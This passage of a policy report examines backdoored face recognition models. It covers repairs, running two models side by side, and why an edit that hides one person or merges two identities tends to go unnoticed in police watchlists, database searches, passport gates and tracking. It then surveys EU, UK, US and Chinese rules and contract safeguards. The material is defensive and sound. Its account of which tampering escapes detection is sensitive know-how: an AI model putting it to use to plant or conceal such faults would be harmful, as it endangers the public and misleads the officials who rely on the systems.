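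Retraining from scratch removes any edit to the weights, but the backdoor could return if the training data are poisoned. Retraining is also expensive. Le Roux and colleagues trained their clean extractors with 120 passes through a large dataset on four Nvidia H100s, which are high-end data-centre processors. They don't report how long this took or what it cost. Retraining makes most sense for the original developer, who can check the data and remove suspicious names.

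Fine-tuning takes less computation because it starts from the existing model. Its effect on the last-layer edit is uncertain, and Zehavi and colleagues don't report testing it as a repair. Fine-tuning on strangers' photographs would probably do little to restore the missing direction, since that direction contributes very little to telling most people apart. Including photographs of the hidden person should work better, but the examiner would have to know who that person is. Cutting out suspicious parts of the network, another common repair, seems a poor choice here because it wouldn't put the missing direction back.

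Khan and colleagues found that the layer before the edit still contains the information needed to recognise the hidden person. An engineer could therefore replace the last layer and train only the new one, on a wide range of people. This should take much less computation than retraining the whole network, but it wouldn't remove a fault from the earlier layers. The engineer should then test the system on that person again, with photographs that weren't used in the repair.

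An agency can also keep using a model it can't fully verify by running a second one beside it. Unnervik's doctoral thesis, *Performing and Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* (2024), presents this model pairing as a way to benefit from a model's normal behaviour while detecting when a backdoor activates. Both networks have to process every image, and Le Roux and colleagues doubt that every system has the computing power for this. Neither they nor Unnervik and colleagues measured the extra computation, but using two networks of similar size would roughly double the amount needed for the extraction step.

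For a watchlist, the two models could search separately and send an alert if either finds a match. Suppose each model normally misses 10% of wanted people and gives false alerts for 0.1% of other passers-by. If one model always fails to recognise a particular man, the other still finds him 90% of the time. Using both models raises the false alert rate to as much as 0.2%. If the concern is impersonation at a passport gate, the system should instead require both models to agree, which would turn away more genuine travellers.

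The protection depends on the models being independent. Two suppliers may have built their products on the same publicly available model, in which case both products could contain the same fault.

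## What happens when surveillance relies on an altered model

An agency that hasn't found the fault in its model will keep acting on the results. People will then notice a mistake mainly when it inconveniences someone. A man whom police stop because of a false alert knows he isn't the person they want and can say so. If the system misses a wanted man, he walks on and the officers have no alert to review.

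At a passport gate, genuine travellers want the system to recognise them, so they complain about a false non-match, while an impostor who benefits from a false match has reason to keep quiet. Someone trying to avoid notice would therefore want a model altered to produce a false match at a border, but a false non-match on a street camera.

| Use | After a false match | After a false non-match | Error more likely to go unnoticed |
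|---|---|---|---|
| Live watchlist | Officers stop the wrong person | A wanted person walks past | False non-match |
| Search of recorded images | An innocent person may become a suspect | The right person is missing from the results | False non-match |
| Passport gate | An impostor gets through | A genuine traveller has to see an officer | False match |
| Officer's phone | The officer takes someone for another person | A false name goes unchallenged | False non-match |
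| Tracking across cameras | Two people's movements become one record | One person's movements look like several people's | Both |

### Live watchlists

Thirteen of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live face recognition in March 2026, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office. In a pilot in Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police switched on and monitored the cameras remotely, while officers waited in the street to make stops and arrests. The force said the system scanned almost half a million people and gave "just one false alert". The civil liberties group Statewatch wrote in *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* that it couldn't check this because the force had not released its full evaluation.

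Even if the figure is right, it covers only false alerts, which police can count because an officer looks at each one. To count misses, they would need another way to know which people on the watchlist had walked past the cameras.

Suppose a watchlist has 6,500 people on it, and the cameras find 65 of them in a year. The other 6,435 entries produce no alert, mostly because those people live elsewhere or use other streets. If an altered model hides one man, his entry looks like thousands of others. The lack of an alert would not surprise an officer who checked his entry, because 99% of entries produce none that year.

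Police might later learn that the system had missed a man if they arrested him for something else and discovered that he had passed a camera every week. To find out why the system missed him, they would need the camera's pictures of him. Deleting the faces of passers-by who don't match protects their privacy, but it also destroys this evidence.

An alteration that makes the model treat a wanted man and an innocent one as the same person is much easier to notice, because the innocent man would repeatedly set off alerts and complain. Officers might still blame an unlucky resemblance, since in the Corsight test the system mistook one volunteer for somebody else on about half her walks, without any known tampering.

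The ICO reports that Essex Police paused its live facial recognition deployments after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks. A fault that affected only one person would be very unlikely to show up in accuracy and bias figures.

### Searches of recorded images

Police search recorded images far more widely. POST reports that the Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records. Forces across the UK search it with a single Cognitec algorithm, so one altered model file could affect all of them.

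The police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, published an inspection of these searches in November 2026. CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, summarises the findings in *Facial recognition technology* (2026). UK police made 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, so about 76,000 returned none.

The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that almost 98% of searches in Scotland produced no match or intelligence lead. The two figures probably measure different things, since software can list a possible match that doesn't help the investigation. In both cases, unsuccessful searches are routine, so an investigator would have little reason to suspect the model.

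A missed match can also leave the investigator with a list of names that are all wrong. Suppose a still from a robbery shows a man whom the last-layer edit hides, and 70% of the squared length of his embedding lies along the removed direction. His similarity to his own custody photograph falls to about 0. The gallery also contains two other men:

- One looks like the robber. He scored 0.41 before the edit and has a component of 0.3 along the removed direction.
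- The other doesn't look much like him, but his photograph has the same head angle and lighting. He scored 0.30 and has a component of 0.05.

The general formula for the edit gives the lookalike a new score of 0.30 and the other man 0.47. At a threshold of 0.35, the robber and his lookalike both drop off the list, and the other man, who had been below the threshold, is now at the top. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the effect in a real gallery.

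A careful reviewer would probably reject a candidate who looks nothing like the robber. An alteration that hides the robber but doesn't change his lookalike's score is more dangerous, because the lookalike then heads the list and the reviewer never sees the photograph that matches better.

Wrongful arrests in New York show what can happen when police accept the wrong candidate, though nothing suggests anyone had tampered with the software. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* describes the arrest of Trevis Williams in April 2025 over a public lewdness incident in Manhattan. Williams said the man police wanted was 5 feet 6 inches tall, while he is 6 feet 2. He spent two days in custody. His lawyer said prosecutors continued the case even after the defence presented evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene. The case was eventually dismissed,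 but Williams said he still thinks about how he might have had to register as a sex offender.

A person who can question a false match may still wait a long time for anyone to listen. The Legal Aid Society, which represented Williams, says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in five years. People who escaped arrest because a search missed them would be much harder to count. They wouldn't want to come forward, and the victims of their later crimes wouldn't know that a search had failed.

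### What reviewers can catch

Police forces rely on people to catch the software's mistakes. In the UK system that POST describes, an operator verifies the matches before passing them to investigators. In *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, the UK government wrote that the police were confident training and established practices protected the public from the algorithm's known bias. The government still thought the issue important enough to ask HMICFRS for an inspection.

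CaraComp reports that inspectors found some officers relied too heavily on possible matches and made too few other checks. Police also did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why.

New York has had similar problems. Its police department's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 face recognition analyses in 2025, about a third of them without a supervisor's review, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), which cites the local news site Patch. The city's Department of Investigation published its report on 17 November 2026, with 17 recommendations. According to *The Chief*, the investigation found that the police largely complied with the city's law on surveillance transparency but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping.

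If New York had reviewed all 26,000 analyses, it would probably have caught more false matches but hardly any more misses. The department's policy says that a match is only an investigative lead and isn't enough to justify an arrest, and a supervisor can check that officers follow that rule. However, reviewers see only the candidates that the software returns, so they can reject a wrong one but can't tell when the right one is missing.

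Investigators also broke department policy by searching with public photographs of celebrities in place of photographs of the suspect. Such a search can find the suspect only if the two look alike, so nobody would think to blame the model when the search fails.

If somebody discovered an alteration, the agency would have to repeat the searches it ran with the altered model, so it would need the original probe images and a log of which version it was using. At the search rate HMICFRS found, a six-month alteration would cast doubt on about 146,000 searches. Running them again would take little computing time, but finding the images and reopening old investigations would take far longer. Anyone the altered model had wrongly matched would need the same records to challenge the result in court.

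The quality of oversight also varies between forces. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster reports seeing differences in practice at recent live deployments. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in August that the ICO had urged police to improve how they govern the data involved. Better procedures would reduce wrongful arrests whatever the cause of the false match, but they would do less to find a person the model has been altered to miss, unless they included tests on people the police already know.

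### Border gates and proof of identity

If an altered model hides a fugitive, an automatic passport gate that uses it won't open for them. The passport photograph really is of the fugitive, but the system can't match it to the face in front of the camera. An officer then compares the two by eye, sees that they match and lets the fugitive through. To the officer, the gate seems to have made an ordinary mistake.

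If the border agency also searches a watchlist by face, the altered model misses the fugitive there too. A name check might still find them, unless the passport is in a false name. The failure at the gate therefore attracts attention but doesn't necessarily lead to an arrest. If the model failed only when the fugitive wore a removable trigger, they could take it off at the gate and avoid the delay.

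An attack that makes the model treat two people as the same person is better suited to a border. The gate opens for either person with either passport, and nobody complains. An agency could discover the problem only by comparing the pictures later, by eye or with an unrelated model.

An alteration that hides someone can also be an attack on that person. A resentful engineer could make a journalist or a former partner unrecognisable to a widely used network. The target might then be unable to use passport gates, open a bank account online or log in to a benefits service.

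If the system failed to recognise a customer, staff would probably tell her to find better lighting, since that usually solves the problem. A company whose published accuracy figures show that its software recognises 99% of customers would have good reason to think the fault lay in her photographs. Unlike people whom a watchlist camera misses, she would know that something was wrong, but she would have no way to show what it was. She would need another way to prove her identity.

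### Officers' phones

Merseyside is one of several UK police forces whose officers can now photograph someone on the street and search police databases for a match. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* explains that officers typically do this when someone refuses to give a name or seems to have given a false one. In London, about 100 officers are trying an app that compares a photograph with about one million custody pictures, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition* (2026). The officers must explain why they are taking the photograph but don't need the person's permission.

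Suppose an officer stops a wanted man who gives his brother's name. A face search using an untampered model would probably find his custody photograph and expose the lie. If the model has been altered to miss him, the search returns no match, just as it would for an honest man the police had never arrested. This makes the false name more believable, and the officer may let him go.

A false match is easier to challenge in this setting because the person is present and may have identity documents, but these help only if the officer will consider them. In 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told the news site 404 Media that US immigration officials had informed the committee that they treated an apparent match from an app called Mobile Fortify as "definitive", and that an officer could ignore a birth certificate showing that the person was an American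 citizen. Thompson's account is secondhand and doesn't show how often officers acted that way. If they did, a merged identity in the app's model could lead them to detain a citizen who had shown them a birth certificate.

A missed match could also harm a lawful resident if an officer took the lack of a result to mean that the person had no immigration record.

Police also use these searches to help people. Liberty Investigates notes that forces use the phone apps to identify people who are unconscious. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a government factsheet, adds that searches of recorded images can identify missing or deceased people. These searches would fail to identify someone who had paid to be unrecognisable and was later unconscious in hospital, so their family might wait much longer for news.

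### Tracking across cameras

Tracking does not involve stopping people or checking them at a gate, so neither kind of error necessarily inconveniences anyone. An analyst sees only a record of where each supposed person has been.

Suppose cameras photograph a man 20 times in a month, giving 190 pairs of sightings. If the last-layer edit makes each pair fail to match 97.41% of the time, as it did on average in Zehavi and colleagues' FaceNet test, about five pairs would still match. If those matches involve mostly different sightings, the system would show about 15 separate people instead of one, most of them seen only once. An analyst looking for repeat visitors to a building might see a man who came twice and have no reason to look further.

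The edit would therefore hide a pattern of behaviour better than it would hide any single visit. An investigator who already knew the man could still recognise him, but only by watching the stored video.

If an alteration instead makes the model treat two people as one, one person's journey to work could end up in the same record as the other's visits to a drug dealer. Neither would learn of this unless police acted on it. The merged record could also give a guilty person an alibi by appearing to place them on another street at the time of the crime, a use Zehavi and colleagues foresaw.

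Such records may become more common. Webster expects face recognition to spread through existing camera networks and into body-worn video and drones. Each new source adds sightings to compare, and an agency that used one extractor for all of them would make the same error in each.

### Open and secret exemptions

Some people have a good reason to be left out of face search results. An undercover officer could be killed if a corrupt colleague ran the officer's photograph through a search and got a real name, and so could a protected witness. An agency can exempt such people openly by publishing the rule and keeping the names confidential. The Illinois settlement with Clearview AI, which lets residents block their faces from search results, is open in this sense because anyone can find out who qualifies and how to apply.

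Agencies have little reason to publish the names on an exemption list, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a list exists. The New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill found what looked like a secret exemption while investigating Clearview. She had asked police officers to search for her photograph in the company's app, and she reported in January 2020 that after the company realised this, its system flagged her face and for a while showed no matches. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, called it a "software bug". Whatever the cause, the officers saw the same result as they would have for someone who was not in the database.

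A secret exemption of this kind is easier to investigate than a backdoor because it works through a database, and databases usually keep logs. In Buenos Aires somebody had removed the logs as well, but the court's specialists could still count 356 manual deletions. A judge can also order a company to hand over a list of blocked faces, which anyone can read without understanding neural networks.

A list of blocked faces has a serious weakness, because a thief who copied it would have a gallery of the staff whose identities the agency most wants to protect. To ignore an undercover officer in every search, the system has to recognise the officer first, so the agency must keep this gallery.

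An alteration to the extractor needs no such gallery and works in any system that uses the network. This could appeal to an intelligence service, because an exemption in its own country's database doesn't protect an officer at a foreign border. But everyone else who relies on the model, such as a foreign police force, a bank or an airport, would also lose the ability to recognise the officer, without having agreed to it. If the officer later committed a crime, the agency that made the change couldn't lift the exemption for investigators without replacing the network.

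Someone might also be able to identify the officer from the weights. With the basic last-layer edit, an examiner who finds the missing direction may be able to work out whose face it matches. The intelligence service would then have given every customer of the supplier a clue to its officer's identity.

An open rule is therefore safer for most purposes, as long as someone outside the agency can check who benefits from it. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Such a body could hold the confidential names, confirm that each person qualified and test whether the model recognised everyone else the police had a right to find. The test would be difficult for the same reasons that any hidden person is hard to find.

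### Who gains and who loses

Some opponents of face surveillance might welcome a model that fails. Webster, who supports a legal framework for police use, says that biometric surveillance conflicts directly with the rights to privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly. If a government uses cameras to identify people at a protest, everyone the system fails to recognise is a little safer. For a dissident facing prison, going unrecognised could matter more than any harm the fault does to ordinary policing.

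This is a good argument for making a repressive system less reliable in general, or for switching it off, but a much weaker one for a backdoor, which leaves the system as reliable as before for nearly everyone. If 5,000 people attend a protest and an altered model hides one of them, the police can still identify the others. They may also trust the results more than they should, because the model passed its accuracy test.

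A trigger protects people only while few others know about it, so it suits a small group that can keep a secret much better than a public movement. If a certain pair of glasses stopped a network from recognising anybody who wore them, activists could in theory protect a whole crowd by handing out thousands of pairs. But the police would soon hear about it and could replace the model or look for people wearing the glasses.

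The people best placed to arrange an alteration are those with access to the model: supplier staff, administrators, intelligence services, and anyone who can influence them with money or threats. Dissidents rarely have access to the system their own government uses. They could publish an altered model and hope that a police supplier adopts it, but its weights might help an examiner identify the people the dissidents were trying to protect.

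How much a hidden person gains depends on whose photographs are in the gallery. The New York Police Department's policy *Facial Recognition* (2026) describes comparing probe images with a gallery of arrest and parole photographs. An alteration would help somebody with a long record a lot, but somebody with no photograph in that gallery has little to gain, because the search couldn't correctly name them anyway. Where a government searches the identity photographs of the whole population, a dissident with no record would also gain, as would an official who takes bribes.

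An altered model mostly harms people who do not know it was altered. They include the victims of someone the police could otherwise have caught, and people who look enough like the hidden person that the system misses them too. An innocent person may also become a suspect because the actual offender is missing from the system's list of possible matches.

Even the person the alteration protects takes a risk, because a routine upgrade could undo it. Nobody would have a reason to warn them, and they might learn of the change only when an officer stopped them in the street.

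## What law and purchasing rules require

Much of the tampering described so far is already a crime. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts meant to impair a computer's operation, and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers intentional damage without authorisation. Prosecutors could use these laws against an intruder who edits a model on a police server, and probably against an engineer who takes a bribe to do it. Someone who uploads an altered model to a public sharing site would be harder to prosecute, because a supplier chose to download the file. Nobody can be prosecuted until someone discovers the fault, so rules on testing, records and purchasing matter more than the size of the penalty.

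### Europe's limits on live identification

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, has banned police from using remote, real-time identification of people in publicly accessible places, with some exceptions, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Police may use it to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to search for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

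A court or an independent authority must approve each use, normally in advance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35*. In an urgent case, police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, police must stop and delete the data, according to the copy of the recital published by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. Before using the system, police must also assess its effect on fundamental rights and, in most cases, register the system.

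None of these steps tests whether the model can recognise the people on the watchlist. A judge who approves a search for a kidnapped child has no particular reason to ask which version of the software the police are running. The limits reduce how often police depend on the software, but the permitted searches are those in which a missed match could do the most harm.

The ban also applies only to identification that is remote, happens in real time, takes place in a publicly accessible space and serves law enforcement, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act*. Unlocking a phone doesn't count as remote identification. In examples published by the European Commission, neither does a face recognition camera that checks for barred fans at a stadium entrance, because people step in front of it to get in.

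### Duties that start in December 2027

The EU's AI Act lists remote biometric identification as "high-risk" in Annex III, which brings duties on accuracy, security and record keeping. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment signed on 8 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. A police force that buys a system today can't yet rely on these duties.

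artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* reproduces the most relevant one. A high-risk system must be accurate and secure to an "appropriate" level throughout its life, and the supplier must declare its accuracy in the instructions. It must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the supplier must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to two kinds of poisoning: manipulation of the training data, and manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training".

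These duties cover a developer who trains on a poisoned dataset or builds on an altered public model. They apply less clearly to the last-layer edit when it is made on the operator's server, because training has finished by then, but the general duty to resist outside interference probably covers it. A dishonest engineer at the supplier isn't obviously a third party, though the supplier would still be responsible for the system it sells. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions, and courts have not yet settled what level of security is "appropriate".

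The accuracy declaration would do little to reveal that a system fails to recognise a chosen person, because one person barely affects an average. The duty to prevent poisoning is more useful, because a regulator could ask what the supplier did to check its data and downloaded components, and punish a supplier that did nothing. Fines for breaking the duties on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

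The 2026 amendment both helps and hinders a buyer who wants to know where a model came from. A company that sells a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers of models and components that covers the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. But the amended text exempts suppliers who offer components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A face extractor on a sharing site, the route Zehavi and colleagues described, could qualify for this exemption. The company that builds the extractor into its product would still be responsible for checking it, but without the help of an agreement.

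Under another change, a high-risk system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general security law for digital products. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it could let a supplier concentrate on familiar problems such as passwords and software updates unless the assessors ask specifically about poisoned weights.

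If a supplier has put even one unit of a model on the EU market before the new high-risk duties start, it can keep selling identical units without meeting those duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a police force could still buy an old design in 2029 that isn't yet subject to the duties. The rule also gives suppliers a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that would make the system more secure.

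Passport gates are largely outside these rules. Annex III excludes systems that only verify whether somebody is who they claim to be, and its entry on border control excludes the verification of travel documents. A model edited to let two people share a passport could therefore be in a product that the Act doesn't treat as high-risk. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so none of the Act's duties apply to an intelligence service's own model.

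### Logs and second opinions

Good records would help an investigator work out which searches an altered model had affected. The AI Act, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, requires a high-risk system to record events automatically over its lifetime, so that people can spot risks and substantial modifications. For remote identification, the records must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data "for which the search has led to a match", and the people who verified the result.

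The minimum log does not have to include the model's version or input data from searches that found no match. Such a log could show that an innocent woman had set off 12 alerts, but not that the cameras had photographed a wanted man 12 times without recognising him. Keeping every unmatched face would solve this problem but intrude too much on privacy. Recording the model's hash with each search would cost almost nothing and add no personal data. The police could also send volunteers whose photographs are on a test watchlist past the cameras, and keep only the results of those walks.

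The AI Act's strongest rule on human review also doesn't catch missed matches. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on an identification from a remote system until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This could stop a wrongful arrest after a false match, including one caused by an edit that makes the model treat two people as the same person. But if the model misses a wanted man, there is no identification to verify. In recital 73, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lawmakers justified the rule by citing the consequences of an "incorrect match".

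Many of the agencies this report covers may not have to follow the rule requiring two-person checks. The compliance site Blue Note Logic quotes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where EU or national law treats the checks as disproportionate.

### Britain's present rules and planned law

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with police face recognition in England and Wales. Police rely on their common-law powers, within limits set by data protection, human rights and equality law. The Home Office has called this legal framework a "patchwork". Computer Weekly reports that the department has admitted a member of the public would have to read four pieces of legislation, plus police guidance and other documents, to understand the rules on live use.

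The most useful existing duty comes from a 2020 case that Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought against South Wales Police. The Court of Appeal held that the force had broken its equality duty because it had never checked, directly or through an independent test, whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, which the judges found understandable, but they held that this secrecy didn't release the police from their duty. A force could quote that ruling to a supplier that refuses to allow testing.

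The government has since argued that independent tests of the algorithms enable forces to meet the equality duty, as Computer Weekly also reports. That may be true for differences between groups, but the duty doesn't cover software that misses one wanted man, because missing him doesn't discriminate against a protected group.

On 4 November 2026 the government announced plans for a new law. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises an independent watchdog, mandatory independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, and a statutory code of practice. In extreme cases, the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. Police would have to show that live use was proportionate and based on intelligence that wanted people might be in the area.

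These are proposals. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, pointed out on 17 November that the Police Reform Bill had yet to reach Parliament. He also asked how national technical standards would emerge, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. Whether the law does anything about tampering will depend on the answers. A watchdog that had a few lawyers but no laboratory could enforce rules on watchlists and signs, but it couldn't examine a model's weights. Bias tests, as the government describes them, would report results for groups, so they could easily miss a model's failure to recognise one chosen person.

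Scotland is further ahead. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Home Office consultation 2025 new legal framework for biometrics and forensics* describes a 2020 Act that defines biometric data broadly, establishes a commissioner who answers to the Scottish Parliament rather than to ministers, and provides for a statutory code of practice.

Britain restricts some suppliers as well. In November 2022 the government told departments to stop installing cameras at sensitive sites if the maker was subject to China's National Intelligence Law. The Procurement Act 2023 also lets ministers bar a supplier from public contracts on national security grounds.

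### Supplier bans and state laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on police face recognition. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards. This guidance excludes national security systems, lets agencies grant waivers, and doesn't bind state or local police, who make most arrests.

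A Washington State law passed in 2020 requires public agencies to make face recognition suppliers provide a technical means for independent tests of accuracy and of unfair differences between groups. Agencies must also test the software in operational conditions before using it for decisions with serious consequences. Few other laws give outsiders a way to run their own photographs through a supplier's model. An examiner who suspected that a model had been made to miss a particular person could use that access to check, if the supplier's terms allowed it.

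The main federal restriction on suppliers is section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019. It bars federal agencies from buying certain telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from five Chinese companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. It also applies when such equipment is a substantial or essential component of another company's system, so it covers components more broadly than the original Kaspersky order did. But an inspector who took a camera apart would be more likely to find a banned chip than to discover that the weights of its face model had been copied from a banned company.

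This rule is different from the US Entity List, though people sometimes confuse the two. The Entity List restricts exports to listed companies, including the Chinese face recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii, but doesn't by itself stop anybody buying from them. Neither measure would detect tampering by a bribed engineer at an American or French supplier.

### China's 2025 measures

China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security, took effect on 1 June 2025. Organisations may install face recognition equipment in public places only when public security requires it, and must put up clear signs. Systems must have access controls, security audits and intrusion detection. An organisation that stores the faces of 100,000 people must register with the provincial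 authorities within 30 working days and describe its purpose, procedures and security measures.

The required security measures might stop an intruder or record the break-in. But their stated aim is to protect facial information, and the regulation doesn't require accuracy testing. The registration form doesn't have to name the model or its supplier. An altered extractor that leaked no photographs could therefore pass most of an inspector's checks.

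The regulation doesn't apply to using faces for research or for training algorithms, and somebody could poison a dataset at the training stage. Several articles also make an exception where other laws or regulations "provide otherwise", so the state could exempt itself. The police ministry helped to write the rules and also helps to enforce them, so outsiders would struggle to learn about a fault in a police system.

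An organisation can't make face recognition the only way to prove identity if another method can achieve the same purpose. This provision would help someone whom an attacker had made unrecognisable to the system. A customer whose bank keeps rejecting her face, for example, could ask for an alternative, though other national rules can override this.

The table sets out how the main rules would affect a model altered to miss one person.

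| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Prevent | Reveal | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer crime laws | In force | May deter intruders | No | Yes, if someone finds the culprit |
| EU limits on live identification | In force | No, but police rely on the model less | No | Only unlawful use |
| EU accuracy and security duties | From December 2027 | Possibly, through checks on data and components | Unlikely | Yes, a negligent supplier |
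| EU logs and two-person check | From December 2027 | No | False matches only | Only failure to follow the rules |
| UK equality duty | In force | No | Group differences only | Courts can rule the use unlawful |
| Planned UK watchdog | Proposed | Unclear | Depends on its technical powers | Possibly, by injunction |
| US section 889 | In force | Only for the named suppliers | No | Suppliers can lose contracts |
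| Washington State testing law | In force | No | Yes, if testers choose the right person | Not its main purpose |
| China's 2025 measures | In force | May stop an intruder | Unlikely | Through other laws |

### What official tests measure

A buyer who can't examine a model may look for an official test result instead, such as one from NIST. Developers send NIST their software in compiled form, and NIST runs it on its own photographs. The developers never see these images, so it is difficult for them to cheat on the accuracy figures. NIST doesn't inspect the training data, search for backdoors or certify products.

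The version that NIST tests may not be the version the developer sells. Developers often submit prototypes, and no NIST rule requires them to sell the same file. A supplier could send NIST a clean model and deliver an altered one, or someone could alter the model between testing and delivery. A high ranking is evidence that the developer can make accurate software, which helps a buyer draw up a shortlist, but it provides no information about the particular file on a police server.

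International standards have a similar limit. ISO/IEC 30107 covers the use of fake faces to test liveness checks. The ISO/IEC 19795 series describes how to measure and report biometric error rates, and a part published in 2024 deals with differences between demographic groups. The series distinguishes tests of an algorithm on stored images, tests with volunteers in a simulated setting, and tests of a working system in its real setting. The third kind comes closest to testing what the police use, but a tester could follow the standard and never include the person the model was altered not to recognise.

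The National Physical Laboratory's tests are more relevant to British police because they cover products and settings that the police use or plan to use. In 2027, forces can start installing a newly tested algorithm for searching recorded images. Each force could check that it received the tested version by comparing the hash of its file with the hash of the file the testers examined. If the supplier has converted the file for different hardware, the force would have to repeat at least part of the test.

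### Terms worth putting in a contract

A public body can write better conditions into its next contract without waiting for a new law. Many police forces may need help writing them. Biometric Update's *UK BSCC notes police biometrics procurement ‘issues,’ welcomes centralization* reports Webster's view that reform could help forces understand the technology they buy. Buying centrally would let one expert team examine the product for all forces, but any fault the team missed would reach every force.

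The contract should make the supplier list where each network in the product came from, who trained it, which datasets and public models went into it, and who changed it afterwards. The buyer can then check whether two supposedly independent products were derived from the same model, although the list can't prove that a model is free of tampering. If an entry is false, the buyer also has a specific statement to sue over, whereas the whistleblowers in the Morpho case lost partly because their allegations lacked detail.

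The supplier should sign every version of the model, and the agency's system should run only signed versions. Since a signature can't reveal changes made before signing, the supplier should also require two people to approve each release. It should keep a record of how it produced the weights so that an examiner can trace a suspicious change.

Retesting after an update is probably the most valuable contract term, if the agency checks individual scores as well as averages. Suppose it has at least two photographs of each of 10,000 people on its watchlist. It compares two photographs of each person using both the old and new versions, and lists anyone whose score has fallen sharply. That takes about 20,000 comparisons, which an ordinary server can easily handle. If one man's score has fallen from 0.7 to 0.05 while nearly everyone else's has hardly changed, the agency should ask the supplier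 why before installing the update. The test can't find a fault that was already in the old version, or one that affects only someone who isn't yet on the list. The contract therefore has to let the agency keep and run old versions, and add people to the test later.

Suppliers will resist giving outsiders access to their models' weights, which are among their most valuable property. An independent laboratory could examine the weights under a confidentiality agreement, or hold a sealed copy of each version for a court to open if a dispute arises. Such a copy would have helped the court in Buenos Aires. At a minimum, the agency's examiners should be able to submit photographs of their choice and see the scores without telling the supplier whom they are testing.

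Buyers in the EU can also ask for the evidence that a supplier will eventually need under the AI Act. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists documented error rates and limits, and reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions. It presents these as yes-or-no questions, but a "yes" doesn't show how many people the supplier tested or whether it looked for altered weights, so a buyer should read the actual reports.

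Finally, the supplier should have to report any break-in to the systems where it trains, stores or builds its models, even without proof that anybody changed the weights. The AI Act's duty to report "serious incidents" may not be enough, because it depends on consequences such as death, serious damage or a breach of fundamental rights, and a failure to recognise a wanted man might not qualify. A fixed reporting deadline of a few days would let the agency compare hashes, switch to an older version and preserve its records before they are lost.

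### Erasing data and erasing recognition

European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some cases, such as when an organisation no longer needs the data or never had a lawful basis for it. The right is weaker against the police, who can keep data they hold lawfully and still need. When the right applies, an operator must delete the person's photographs and the embeddings made from them. This removes her from the operator's gallery, but the network can still match new photographs of her to each other.

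The law is harder to apply to a model's weights. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. A regulator might therefore order a company to delete or retrain a model it had built unlawfully. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. However, deleting a model doesn't make anyone unrecognisable to other systems.

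Making someone unrecognisable is different from deleting her data, and erasure law doesn't clearly require it. The operator would have to collect photographs of her, use them to change the model and keep some to check that the change still works after each update. It would then hold more data about her, even if she had asked it to hold less. An operator that offers this service should treat it as a separate request, with its own consent and an independent record, so that nobody can disguise a secret exemption as a privacy request.

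Under Chinese law, a person can withdraw consent to the processing of their face, but this doesn't undo earlier processing. The 2025 measures don't cover the training of algorithms.

### A ban or regulated use

In a 2023 argument reported in Biometric Update's *Defining remote biometric identification technically and legally*, campaigners for a ban objected that even if police are looking for one person, "every single person gets scanned". They wanted to prohibit both live and later identification by anybody in all public places, without exceptions. They would still have allowed one-to-one verification, such as at passport gates.

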